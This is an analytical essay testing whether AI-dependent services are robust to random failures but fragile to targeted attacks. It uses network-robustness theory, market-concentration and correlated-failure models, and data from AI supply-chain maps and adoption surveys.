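# Is AI-dependent infrastructure robust to accidents but fragile to targeted attack?

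## The claim and the systems it is about

AI-dependent infrastructure consists of services that use an artificial intelligence model while they run, such as a hospital tool that turns a recorded consultation into notes, or a bank's support agent. Few of the organisations that run these services train the model themselves, and fewer still own the data centres or make the chips it runs on. Most rent or buy these from suppliers. The organisations and components that an AI service needs to run (chips, data centres, models, software, data) make up its AI supply chain. At several points in the chain, many users share the same few suppliers.

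In 2000, physicists deleted nodes from maps and computer models of networks. Networks with this shape, in which a few nodes are highly connected, survived random deletion well but fell apart quickly when the best-connected nodes were deleted first. If AI-dependent infrastructure behaves the same way, most faulty updates, power cuts and fires should do little harm overall, but an attacker who picked the right supplier could stop many services at once.

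### The claim in a form that evidence could refute

A dependency graph represents such a system as a set of nodes, one for each organisation or component, with an arrow from each supplier to each user that needs it. A hub is a node on which an unusually large share of the others depend. An accident is a failure that nobody chose, while in a targeted attack someone selects the node in order to do damage. The claim is that damage stays small when nodes fail at random but grows fast when an adversary picks them.

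In a simple example, 99 customers depend on one model provider and not on each other. If one of these 100 nodes fails at random, there is a 99% chance that it is a customer and one service stops, and a 1% chance that it is the provider and everything stops. The average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or 1.99 nodes. An attacker who knows which node is the provider can hit it every time and take down all 100, about fifty times the average accidental loss.

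About half of that 1.99 comes from the single case in which a random failure hits the hub. So even in a system that fits the claim perfectly, half the long-run damage from accidents comes from a rare, total outage, which a short record of past failures may not include. If failures are independent and each is fully repaired before the next, it takes 69 of them before the hub is more likely than not to have been hit, so a long period without a total outage is weak evidence of robustness.

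For larger graphs, let $R(k)$ be the average share of services lost when $k$ nodes fail at random, and let $A(k)$ be the share lost when an adversary with full knowledge of the map picks the $k$ nodes whose joint failure does the most damage. $A(k)$ is never smaller than $R(k)$, because the worst case is always at least as bad as the average. Targeted attacks can therefore do at least as much harm as accidents in any system, whether or not it depends on AI. The claim is informative only because it also requires $R(k)$ to stay low and $A(k)$ to be high already when $k$ is one or two.

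Either part of the claim can be false while the other is true. Robustness to accidents depends on all nodes being about equally likely to fail, which isn't guaranteed. If the hub accounts for one failure in ten instead of one in a hundred, the average loss in the example rises from 1.99 nodes to 10.9. Real hubs could fail more or less often than other nodes. A large provider can afford more backup equipment and engineers than its customers can, but it may also change its software more often and run it under heavier load. Accidents can also have a common cause, where one fault or condition makes several seemingly separate services fail together rather than one at a time.

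Fragility to attack depends on the customers having no other provider. If each of the 99 has a second provider with room for all of them, plus working failover (the switch to that second provider when the first one fails), losing the hub removes only one node. Good defences make the damage from an attack less likely but don't reduce its size. A system could therefore be robust to both accidents and attacks, or fragile to both, and the comparison with the networks of 2000 would fail in either case.

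### The path of one request

A doctor who stops recording a consultation and waits for the notes sets off much the same sequence as a bank customer who types a question to a support agent.

The recording starts in the application, the software the doctor sees. It captures the audio, attaches instructions and perhaps some earlier records, and displays the result. Many companies sell such tools, and none dominates across all professions. Even this top layer depends on several suppliers. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, list the components of a hypothetical meeting-summary system: the underlying model with its training data, whatever was used to specialise it for the field, the sources it looks up, the standing instructions in its prompt, and the surrounding program.

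The application reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands that one program uses to request work from another. Many organisations put an API gateway between the two, which checks credentials, counts usage, enforces limits and routes each request to a model. Kong and LiteLLM make gateway software, OpenRouter runs a gateway as a service, and the large cloud companies sell their own. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) recommends a layer like this because it lets a firm switch model providers without rebuilding the application. The layer also adds a component that every request must pass through.

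The next layer is the network front end, whose machines translate the provider's name into an address, absorb hostile traffic, handle the encrypted connection and pass the request to a working data centre. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly are prominent suppliers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate their own front ends. The doctor's application may well sit behind a front end too, in which case a single request could pass through the same company twice.

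The front end relies on a model provider, which trains the model and runs it for others. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the strongest models. Companies including Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish models that anyone can download and run. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if the provider's service goes down, but it still needs computers to run it on.

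For most users that place is a cloud region, which is a provider's cluster of sites in one area. The main suppliers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others include Oracle and specialists such as Crusoe. Each region is divided into availability zones, which are designed so that they should fail independently. They have separate buildings and power supplies to protect against fires and power cuts, but they can still share the software that manages the region, and a fault in that software can spread across zones.

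At the bottom are the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia is the leading designer; AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives, and Broadcom works with several companies on custom designs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Sheh and Geappen cite two findings from earlier economic work: that Nvidia has few substitutes, because so much other software relies on its CUDA programming platform, and that Nvidia itself relies on TSMC. Chips already in servers keep working if the factory stops. Losing a cloud region can therefore interrupt the doctor's request within seconds, while losing TSMC would not affect it that day but would cause a shortage of capacity over months. An arrow on a dependency graph can represent either kind of dependence, and a test that mixes them will give a muddled answer.

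The layers are also less separate than they appear on the path. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps 4,520 organisations, after filtering, using business relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud regions, trains models and sells applications. Some links connect companies within the same layer. OpenAI distributes its models through Google Cloud as well as Microsoft, and ByteDance has reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. A customer with two model providers may therefore depend on the same cloud for both.

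That map is the broadest available picture of who supplies whom, but it has limits as a test of robustness. Cen and colleagues began their searches from 36 model providers, so coverage is thickest around those companies, and public documents leave out private contracts. The nodes are also whole organisations, whereas accidents usually disable only a zone, a region or one piece of software. When one Google region goes down, most of Google keeps running. Deleting "Google" from the map is closer to a bankruptcy or a government ban than to an engineering incident, so the measured robustness will depend a good deal on what the analyst counts as a node.

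### Using AI and needing it

A dependency graph should include an arrow only where the user needs the supplier, and many users of AI do not. Shelby sorts AI components into three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual process, and irreducible if the service would fail without it. The bank's support agent is degradable as long as the bank keeps a contact centre with enough staff to handle the volume. If the bank cuts those staff because the agent works so well, the agent becomes closer to irreducible, even though nobody decided that it should. Shelby's example of an irreducible component is a model that screens payments at a firm that has scrapped its old rule-based system. On this view, a written fallback plan does not make a component degradable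 unless the firm has the people to carry it out, which seems right.

Official surveys mostly measure use. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Since then it has asked about any business function, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, points out that a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for and a business that has only automated its customer service both count as using AI, though they use it in different ways.

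*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. In their summary of the work, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57% of adopters use AI in only one to three business functions, and that 66% use it solely to assist with tasks, not to replace them or create new ones.

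European figures look similar. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU statistics agency, and 7.2% used it to convert speech into machine-readable form, as the hospital tool does. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of firms of that size used AI in June 2026, but only 10% of those users, or about 3.5% of all firms of that size, described their use as extensive. The 3.5% figure is rough because the question was new and large firms often did not know the answer.

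Finance is much further along in adopting AI. In the survey that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), adoption was 86%, up from 75% in the 2024 edition (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Outside suppliers' AI is present in 53% of the systems that the survey classes as high-materiality (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Of these figures, the last comes closest to measuring dependence on suppliers, but it does not show how many of those systems have a working fallback.

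Adoption figures can miss some dependence on AI. A firm that does not use AI can depend on a supplier that does, and staff may use AI without their employer's knowledge or even their own. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet for medical records whose keyboard acquires AI-based text prediction in a routine update. Even so, the number of services that would stop if they lost AI is probably well below the adoption figures in most industries today, though nobody can work out that number from the figures.

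### What "fragile" can mean

Failure most plainly means an availability failure, in which the service stops or slows and users notice. The 99 customers above suffer one when their provider goes down. How much it matters depends on how long it lasts, which a count of failed nodes doesn't measure. A doctor can type up notes by hand for an afternoon, but a hospital that has to do so for a month may need more staff.

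A system can also be fragile because failure spreads. In a cascade, one failure causes others, as when a failed provider's customers all switch to a second provider with too little spare capacity (the extra load it can carry before it fails). The original example excludes cascades because its customers only stop. Once customers can react, the backup provider that protected them can fail next.

In an integrity failure, the service keeps responding, but its answers or code are wrong or corrupted. This can happen by accident. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model whose firm moves into a new customer segment. The model still returns every score on time and the monitoring shows a healthy service, but the lending decisions get steadily worse. An attacker who tampered with a shared model could deliberately cause a similarly hidden failure for all 99 customers at once. A second provider is little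 help then, because without an alarm nobody knows to switch. A doctor knows to write notes by hand when the transcription tool is down, but may sign a summary containing an invented test result when the tool is running.

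## Why some networks survive random failures but not targeted ones

The network research behind the claim deals only with availability failures. A node either works or disappears along with its links, and the researchers measure how well the remaining nodes can still reach one another.

### The simulations of 2000

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Each link has two ends, so the nodes in both networks had four links on average, but one network spread its links more evenly than the other.

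In the homogeneous network, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi had studied, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. Most nodes have about four links, and a node with forty is practically impossible. The other network grows one node at a time. Each new node links to two existing nodes, and a node with twice as many links is twice as likely to receive each new one. Nodes that gain links early therefore tend to gain more, so about half the nodes have only two links while a few have hundreds. For large numbers of links $d$, the share of nodes with $d$ links falls roughly as $1/d^3$. A distribution that falls as a fixed power of $d$ is a power law, and physicists call a network with such a distribution scale-free because it has no typical number of links.

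Albert and colleagues imitated accidents by deleting nodes at random and attacks by deleting nodes in order, starting with the one with the most links. They tracked the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, this average stayed the same when they deleted 5% of nodes at random but doubled when they deleted the best-connected 5%. In the homogeneous network, it rose steadily and by about the same amount with either method.

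They also tracked the largest connected cluster, the biggest set of nodes that can still reach one another. After the scale-free network had lost 18% of its nodes at random, about 8,000 of the 8,200 surviving nodes were still in one cluster. When an attack removed the same share, the network broke into small pieces.

The preprint of the paper gives 28% as the matching breaking point for the homogeneous network. But a formula in Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, gives 75% for random deletion when nodes average four links. *Nature*, which published the original paper, also printed an *Erratum* to it in 2001. The 75% figure is safer for comparing the two kinds of network because it follows from a short calculation, set out below.

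Albert and colleagues then repeated the test on two real maps. One covered the Internet of the time as 6,209 autonomous systems, each a network run by one operator, such as an internet provider or a university. Randomly removing 2.5% of them had no effect on the average path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. (The later review extends the harmless range of random loss to 60%.) Under attack, the Internet map broke into disconnected pieces after losing about 3% of its nodes. The other map, a sample of 325,729 web pages, did so at 6.7%. That attack targeted the pages with the most outgoing links, because counting incoming links would have required a map of the whole web, so it may have missed some of the most linked-to pages.

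Three per cent of 6,209 operators is about 186, all removed at once, and 18% of the scale-free model is 1,800 nodes. None of these networks fell apart after losing one or two nodes. Barabási explains in his textbook, *Network Science*, that losing a single hub usually won't break up a network, because the other hubs still hold it together. The claim about AI is stronger, since it requires that losing one or two suppliers cause severe damage. If AI services are that fragile, the cause must be something the simulations left out, such as customers who stop operating when their supplier does. The simulations also left out traffic that could overload surviving nodes, and any second network that the first one relied on.

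Albert and Barabási describe an ecological test that comes closer to measuring dependence. Solé and Montoya deleted species from food webs and counted how many others then lost the species they needed to survive. These secondary extinctions stayed below 10% even when many species were removed at random. They rose sharply when the best-connected species were removed first, and the webs fell apart after about 20% of species had gone.

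### The point at which a network falls apart

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), worked out how many random deletions a network can take. They considered what happens when you follow a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. The route can continue only if that node has another link. If nodes reached this way have fewer than two links on average, including the one just used, most routes soon end and the network is in fragments. If they have more than two, routes keep branching and one cluster contains a sizeable share of the network.

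A node reached by following a link is not a typical node. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a random link as a node with one. Let $P(d)$ be the share of nodes with $d$ links, and let angle brackets stand for an average over all nodes. The chance of arriving at a node with $d$ links is then $dP(d)/\langle d\rangle$, so the average number of links at the node reached is

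$$\kappa = \sum_d d\,\frac{dP(d)}{\langle d\rangle} = \frac{\langle d^2\rangle}{\langle d\rangle}.$$

The network holds together as long as $\kappa$ is above 2. Molloy and Reed had reached the same condition earlier by a different route.

Now suppose a fraction $f$ of the nodes fails at random. A surviving node keeps each of its links with probability $1-f$, the chance that the neighbour also survived. A node that began with $d$ links keeps $(1-f)d$ of them on average, and the average square of the number it keeps is $(1-f)^2d^2 + f(1-f)d$. Averaging both over all nodes and dividing the second by the first gives the new value of $\kappa$:

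$$\kappa' = \kappa(1-f) + f.$$

The network falls apart when $\kappa'$ drops to 2, which happens at

$$f_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}.$$

In the homogeneous network, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, so $\langle d^2\rangle = \langle d\rangle^2 + \langle d\rangle$. That makes $\kappa$ equal to $\langle d\rangle + 1$ and the breaking point $1 - 1/\langle d\rangle$, or 0.75 when nodes average four links. At that point, the surviving nodes average one link each, the known minimum for such a network to hold together.

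In a network where some nodes have far more links than others, the squares make $\kappa$ much larger. A single node with 1,000 links adds as much to the sum of squares as 62,500 nodes with four links each. Suppose the number of links per node follows a power law, $P(d) \propto d^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3. As the network grows, the average number of links approaches a fixed value, but the average square keeps rising because the largest node keeps gaining links. So $\kappa$ grows without limit, and $f_c$ approaches 1.

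Cohen and colleagues used $\gamma = 2.5$ for the Internet, with at least one link per node. This makes $\kappa$ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network of a million nodes has a $\kappa$ of about 100 and a breaking point of about 99%. Barabási applies the formula to a map of 192,244 routers, the machines that forward traffic, and gets a breaking point of about 97%. At $\gamma = 3.5$ the average squared number of links stays finite, and Cohen and colleagues' simulated networks collapsed after losing about half their nodes.

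Random failures are no more likely to hit a hub than any other node. If half of all nodes fail at random, about half the hubs survive, and a surviving hub that began with 1,000 links still has about 500. The ordinary nodes that survive can still reach one another through it.

A network with a breaking point of 97% can suffer severe harm before it reaches that point. If 96% of its nodes fail, the services on those nodes stop, and many surviving nodes lose all their links and drop out of the cluster. The share of services lost, $R$ in the earlier definition, would then be above 96%. The cluster measure suits a network meant to connect the surviving nodes better than it suits a supply chain, where each lost service matters.

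The formula also describes very large networks with many hubs, where random differences in which hubs fail average out. If half the nodes in a network with one hub fail at random, there is a 50% chance that the hub is among them, and an average over many such networks would not describe what happens to any one of them. An AI supply chain with three main cloud providers is much closer to a network with one hub than to a network with thousands.

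### What changes under attack

The same condition also applies to targeted attacks. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) showed that deleting the best-connected nodes damages a network in two ways. It limits how many links any remaining node has, which removes the largest squares from $\kappa$. It also destroys every link to a deleted node. Because the deleted nodes had so many links, the share of links lost is much larger than the share of nodes. For $\gamma = 2.5$, deleting the top fraction $f$ of nodes destroys about $f^{1/3}$ of the links at the remaining nodes, which is about 22% when $f$ is 1%. The remaining nodes then form a network with no very large hubs that has also lost 22% of its links at random, so the formula for random failure applies to it.

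Solving Cohen and colleagues' equation for $\gamma = 2.5$ shows that the network breaks apart when a targeted attack has removed about 5.6% of its nodes, compared with 99% under random failure. The network degrades before it reaches that point, because paths between the surviving nodes become much longer.

Even 5.6% was too generous. In their *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* (2001), Dorogovtsev and Mendes showed that the calculation "seriously overestimates the resilience" of scale-free networks. Cohen and colleagues had treated the number of links as a continuous quantity, and in their simulations they rounded it to the nearest whole number. Theory and simulation agreed because both used the same approximation. With that rounding, about 46% of nodes have a single link, whereas an exact power law with $\gamma = 2.5$ gives about 75%. These nodes are dead ends,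 and a network with more of them breaks sooner. Dorogovtsev and Mendes derived an exact condition for the breaking point:

$$\sum_{d \le D} d(d-1)P(d) = \langle d\rangle,$$

where $D$ is the largest number of links that the attacker leaves in place, and the average on the right is the one before the attack. For $\gamma = 2.5$ this gives about 1.8%, a third of the earlier figure. The correction makes the contrast between accidents and attacks larger.

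The condition works for any distribution of links, provided they join nodes at random. For the homogeneous network with an average of four links, it gives a breaking point of about 36% under attack, roughly half the 75% for random failure. Attacks do more damage than random failures in this network too, because some nodes have eight or nine links even though the distribution is fairly uniform. For the growing network of 2000, the condition gives about 17%, close to the 18% in the simulation.

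To break the network apart, an attacker has to remove many more nodes than just the largest hubs. In a network of a million nodes, the 1.8% breaking point is 18,000 nodes, including every node with ten or more links. Deleting only the hundred largest would destroy less than 5% of the links at the remaining nodes, and the network would stay in one piece. The theory therefore supports a large gap between the effects of accidents and attacks only when attackers can hit a great many nodes.

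### Networks that people design

These calculations assume that each node has a set number of links, which are otherwise placed at random. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argue in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* that this assumption is wrong for the Internet's routers, and that the router network doesn't have the "Achilles' heel" of highly connected nodes.

A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Operators put routers with a few fast links in the core, where traffic from many customers comes together, and routers with many slow links at the edge, where each link serves a home or office that sends little traffic. Li and colleagues describe the core of the Internet as a mesh of high-bandwidth routers with few links each, shaped by trade-offs between technology, cost and performance. In this design, the routers with the most links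 are at the edge, so losing one cuts off only its own customers.

Suppose a provider has ten core routers. Each links to three other core routers and to ten edge routers, and each edge router serves 50 homes. An edge router therefore has 51 links, while a core router has only 13. An attacker who targets the machine with the most links will hit an edge router and cut off 50 of the 5,000 homes. Hitting a core router would cut off 500. But if every edge router also had a link to a second core router with enough spare capacity, losing one core router would cut off no homes. The number of links is a poor guide to the damage in both versions.

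Two networks can therefore have the same number of links at each node but different weak points. To tell such networks apart, Li and colleagues take each link, multiply the numbers of links that its two nodes have, and add up the products. The total is high when the best-connected nodes, or hubs, link to one another and form a core, and low when they sit apart, towards the edge. Random wiring tends to give high totals, so a theory that assumes it will tend to predict hubs in the middle.

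The objection is strong for routers but weaker for the map that Albert and colleagues attacked, whose nodes were whole operators. *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (Oehlers and Fabian, 2021) cites research finding that the best-connected operators also tend to lie on many of the shortest paths. It adds that researchers have not agreed on which model describes the Internet best. Still, deleting an operator means switching off all its routers at once, often across several cities, which no fault in a single machine does. Deleting "Google" from the map of AI companies had the same problem.

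For AI, the objection doesn't affect $A(k)$, because $A(k)$ isn't defined in terms of links. But it does mean that counting links isn't a reliable way to find the most damaging nodes, because a company can have many business relationships on the map by Cen and colleagues even if few services would stop without it.

Li and colleagues explain the fragility of designed systems differently. They compare the scale-free account with models based on highly optimized tolerance, an idea that the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, one of Li's co-authors, developed in the late 1990s. In these models, designers with a limited budget tune a system to withstand the disturbances they expect. The system copes very well with those but is badly exposed to disturbances that nobody planned for and to mistakes in the design itself.

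The standard illustration is a forest. A forester wants as many trees as possible but has to leave some strips bare as firebreaks. If lightning nearly always strikes one corner, the best plan puts many firebreaks there and few elsewhere. Ordinary fires then stay small and the forest yields a lot of timber, but a spark where lightning rarely strikes can burn down much of the forest. That fire spreads because there are few firebreaks to stop it, not because the trees there are hubs.

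The Internet's designers expected routers to fail, so its protocols send traffic around a failed one. They cope much less well with a router that keeps running but announces false routes, because routers largely accept each other's announcements without checking them. Oehlers and Fabian point out that errors in the Border Gateway Protocol, which carries these announcements between operators, can disrupt connections without damaging physical equipment.

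In the scale-free account, how well a network survives a disturbance depends on whether someone selects the target; under highly optimized tolerance, it depends more on whether the designers anticipated the disturbance. An accident such as a mistyped routing update can do great damage, while the companies that run network front ends routinely deal with floods of hostile traffic. A system can be vulnerable both to targeted attacks and to unanticipated disturbances. But if highly optimized tolerance describes AI services well, some accidents should be among the worst events they suffer, and searching for hubs would not reveal their causes in advance.

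### Hubs without a power law

Albert and colleagues wrote that only scale-free networks show this unusual tolerance of random failure. The argument that AI-dependent infrastructure is robust to accidents but fragile to attack therefore seems to depend on whether AI's supply chain follows a power law. Network scientists disagree about how common power laws are in any field.

Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, examined 927 network data sets, about half of them biological and the rest social, technological, informational or transport-related. They fitted a power law to the best-connected nodes in each, tested whether it could plausibly have produced the data, and compared it with four other distributions. Only 4% of the data sets met the strongest standard of evidence for a power law, which required an exponent between 2 and 3 and passing nearly all the statistical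 tests. The weakest possible standard, met by 52%, required little more than that no alternative fit better. In the published version, Broido and Clauset (2019) report that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve, fits most of the networks as well as a power law or better.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that real data never follow a pure power law, just as falling objects on Earth never move exactly as Newton's laws predict without friction. They count a distribution as a power law if it behaves like one for very large numbers of links, even if it doesn't for smaller numbers. They applied three methods of estimating the exponent to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each. By their definition, 49% of the undirected networks (those whose links have no direction) followed power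 laws.

Much of this dispute is about what "scale-free" means. Holme (2019) argues in *Rare and everywhere* that better terminology would make the controversy unnecessary, and for robustness that seems right. Voitalov and colleagues count networks with exponents up to 5 as scale-free, a limit they call arbitrary, but Cohen and colleagues' calculation gives near-total tolerance of random failure only for exponents of 3 or less. A network can therefore be scale-free under the looser definition and still fall apart when a moderate share of its nodes fails at random.

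An analyst can also skip the label and calculate $\kappa$ directly from the numbers of links. Broido and Clauset found that the networks in their collection generally had heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large nodes are much more common than in a homogeneous network, whether or not a power law fitted. Li and colleagues argue that highly connected central hubs require only high variability in the number of links. Barabási's textbook gives estimates of the breaking point for ten real networks, including these five:

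| Network | Random failure | Random failure after random rewiring | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Email | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Protein interactions | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Citations between papers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The third column shows a network with the same number of nodes and links, but with the links placed at random. The power grid's link counts fall off exponentially rather than following a power law, and the grid tolerates random failure about as well as its randomly linked version does. Even so, an attack breaks it after a third as many losses as random failure does. The citation network is so dense that an attacker would have to delete three-quarters of it to break it.

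A network's robustness to attack depends on the links between its ordinary nodes as well as on its hubs. For example, take two artificial networks in which 2% of the nodes are hubs, the average node has four links, and the links are placed at random. In the first, each ordinary node has two links and each hub has 102. In the second, each ordinary node has three links and each hub has 53. Neither distribution resembles a power law. Both networks are very robust to accidents. By the formula for random failure, the first breaks only after losing about 98% of its nodes, and the second after losing about 93%. If an attacker removes the hubs first, the first network breaks at about 2%, when nearly all its hubs are gone. The second survives the loss of all its hubs and breaks only at about 33%, because its ordinary nodes still have enough links to one another.

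So a network can keep its hubs and most of the protection they give against accidents, and still withstand an attack on the hubs. Barabási reaches a similar result when he looks for the design that, for a given number of links, best resists both accidents and attacks. That design has one very large hub, and its other nodes all have the same number of links. If that number is large enough, the other nodes stay connected even without the hub.

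The extra links cost money unless the designer can take them from the hubs. In Barabási's smallest example, six outer nodes are each linked only to a hub, so removing the hub isolates them all. Linking the outer nodes to each other prevents this but doubles the number of links from six to twelve. For a hospital or a bank that uses AI, the equivalent is failover to a second supplier, which costs money even while the first is working.

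## How concentrated the AI supply chain is and what that does to losses

In a dependency graph, a customer needs particular suppliers and stops when one of them stops, even if everything else stays connected. This differs from a communication network, where traffic can take another route and a node keeps working as long as it has some path to the others. If a hospital's only model provider goes down, it doesn't help that the hospital can still reach its bank, its cloud company and the rest of the Internet.

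The share of customers each supplier serves, how often suppliers fail, and whether they fail at the same time are therefore a better starting point than the largest connected cluster.

### From market shares to losses

Suppose that every customer relies on exactly one supplier, and that supplier $i$ serves a share $s_i$ of all customers. Let $X_i$ equal 1 when that supplier is down and 0 when it is working. The share of customers down at any moment is

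$$L = \sum_i s_i X_i.$$

If every supplier is down with the same probability $p$, each $X_i$ averages $p$. The shares add up to 1, so the average loss is

$$E[L] = p\sum_i s_i = p.$$

Concentration has dropped out of the result. A monopoly and a thousand small suppliers cause the same average loss if they are equally reliable. What concentration changes is the variance. If suppliers fail independently, each adds $s_i^2\,p(1-p)$ to it, which gives

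$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2 = p(1-p)\,\mathrm{HHI}.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares. It runs from near 0, when there are many small suppliers, to 1, when there is only one. Competition authorities use it to judge how concentrated a market is, and in this model it also determines how much losses vary around their average. An attacker who can remove one supplier picks the largest, so the loss from a targeted attack, $A(1)$, is the largest share $s_i$.

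Compare a market split 50, 30 and 20% with one split equally among ten suppliers, and let each supplier be down 1% of the time, or 3.65 days a year:

| | Shares of 50, 30 and 20% | Ten equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Average share of customers down | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Time with at least one supplier down | 11 days a year | 35 days a year |
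| Time with at least half of customers down | 3.7 days a year | under a second a year |
| Loss if an attacker removes one supplier | 50% | 10% |

Loss events are three times as frequent in the ten-supplier market as in the concentrated one, but they are nearly always small. The concentrated market loses the same amount in total, but in fewer, larger events.

When the largest supplier fails by accident, half of all customers go down, exactly as they would in an attack. An attacker only makes this happen more often, or at a worse time. The fiftyfold gap between the average accidental loss of 1% and the 50% loss from an attack therefore doesn't show that the concentrated market is robust to accidents. In the networks of 2000, random failures did little harm because most of them hit one of the thousands of ordinary nodes around each hub. With three suppliers, one supplier failure in three hits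 the largest, and the average loss from a single random supplier failure is 33%, not far below the 50% from an attack.

### Suppliers that fail more often, or together

The model assumed that all suppliers are equally reliable. If each supplier $i$ is instead down with probability $p_i$, the average loss becomes $\sum_i s_i p_i$, and the largest supplier's reliability affects it most. In the 50, 30 and 20% market, raising the largest supplier's downtime from 1% to 3% doubles the average loss to 2%. Cutting that downtime from 1% to 0.2% lowers the average loss to 0.6%.

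Concentration can therefore reduce accidental losses if it comes with better engineering. Suppose a monopolist that is down 0.5% of the time replaces ten equal suppliers that are each down 1% of the time. The average loss halves, while the loss from removing one supplier rises from 10% to 100%. This matches the original claim's pattern of smaller losses from accidents and larger losses from attacks, but it results from the monopolist's reliability rather than the shape of the network.

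Suppliers may also fail together, because they share a cloud region, a piece of software or a power grid. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two suppliers' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail at the same moment. Each pair of different suppliers then adds a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$, weighted by the product of their shares. Those products add up to $1-\mathrm{HHI}$ over all ordered pairs, so

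$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\left[\mathrm{HHI} + \rho\,(1-\mathrm{HHI})\right].$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.31$, the ten equal suppliers have the same variance as the independent 50, 30 and 20% market. At $p$ = 1%, when one supplier is down, any other is down 32% of the time, compared with 1% if failures were independent. Adding suppliers can't bring the variance below $\rho\,p(1-p)$. At $\rho = 0.1$, losses with an unlimited number of tiny suppliers vary as much as with ten equal, independent ones, and at $\rho = 1$ market shares don't affect the variance.

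Correlation between supplier failures doesn't change the average loss or what an attacker gains by removing a single supplier. But an attacker who can reach a component that several suppliers share can take them all down at once. The node that matters is then the shared component, which a list of the suppliers' market shares won't include.

Insurers care about this variance because they can absorb many small losses only if the losses don't all come at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so losses may be correlated. Selling more policies doesn't spread the risk if the customers all rely on the same provider. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of upstream model providers, because they consider these losses uninsurable for now.

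Accidents therefore stay mild on average only if large suppliers fail no more often than small ones. Each individual accident stays small only if suppliers don't fail together and no supplier is very large. Market data provide direct evidence of how large suppliers are, but only indirect evidence of whether large suppliers fail more often or suppliers fail together.

### What the map of AI companies measures

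Cen and colleagues also used their map to measure concentration across the whole supply chain. To build it, they searched Google for the name of each of the 36 model providers alongside words such as "partnership" or "investment", covering each month since November 2022. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each page twice and labelled each relationship by type, direction and whether it was established, proposed or over.

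This produced 100,079 relationships among 15,406 names. Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same organisation and removed people, competitors, ended relationships and organisations that appeared fewer than three times. The resulting map has 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four. The relationships in the map therefore seem fairly accurate, but this kind of check can't reveal missing ones.

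Partnerships, provisions and investments are the most common types of edge. Provisions, in which one organisation supplies goods, services or access to another, are closest to the arrows of a dependency graph. Google has the most established provision links, with 426, followed by Microsoft (331), OpenAI (311), Nvidia (275), Anthropic (236) and Amazon (198). The gaps nearly vanish when Cen and colleagues count every organisation within two steps downstream, with Google reaching 1,019, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017. Amazon has fewer than half as many direct links as Google but reaches almost as many organisations once its customers' customers are counted.

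Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, a method that ranks organisations from upstream to downstream by who supplies whom. TSMC was furthest upstream, followed by the chip company Groq and the cloud company Crusoe. Yet TSMC is not among the 15 organisations with the most provision links, which supports Li and colleagues' warning about counting links.

The search design also influences the rankings. The 15 best-connected organisations, whether ranked by provisions or by all business relationships, are all among the 36 providers the search started from. Many of them would surely rank high on any map, but coverage is most thorough around those 36, so other organisations could belong in the top 15 and have been missed.

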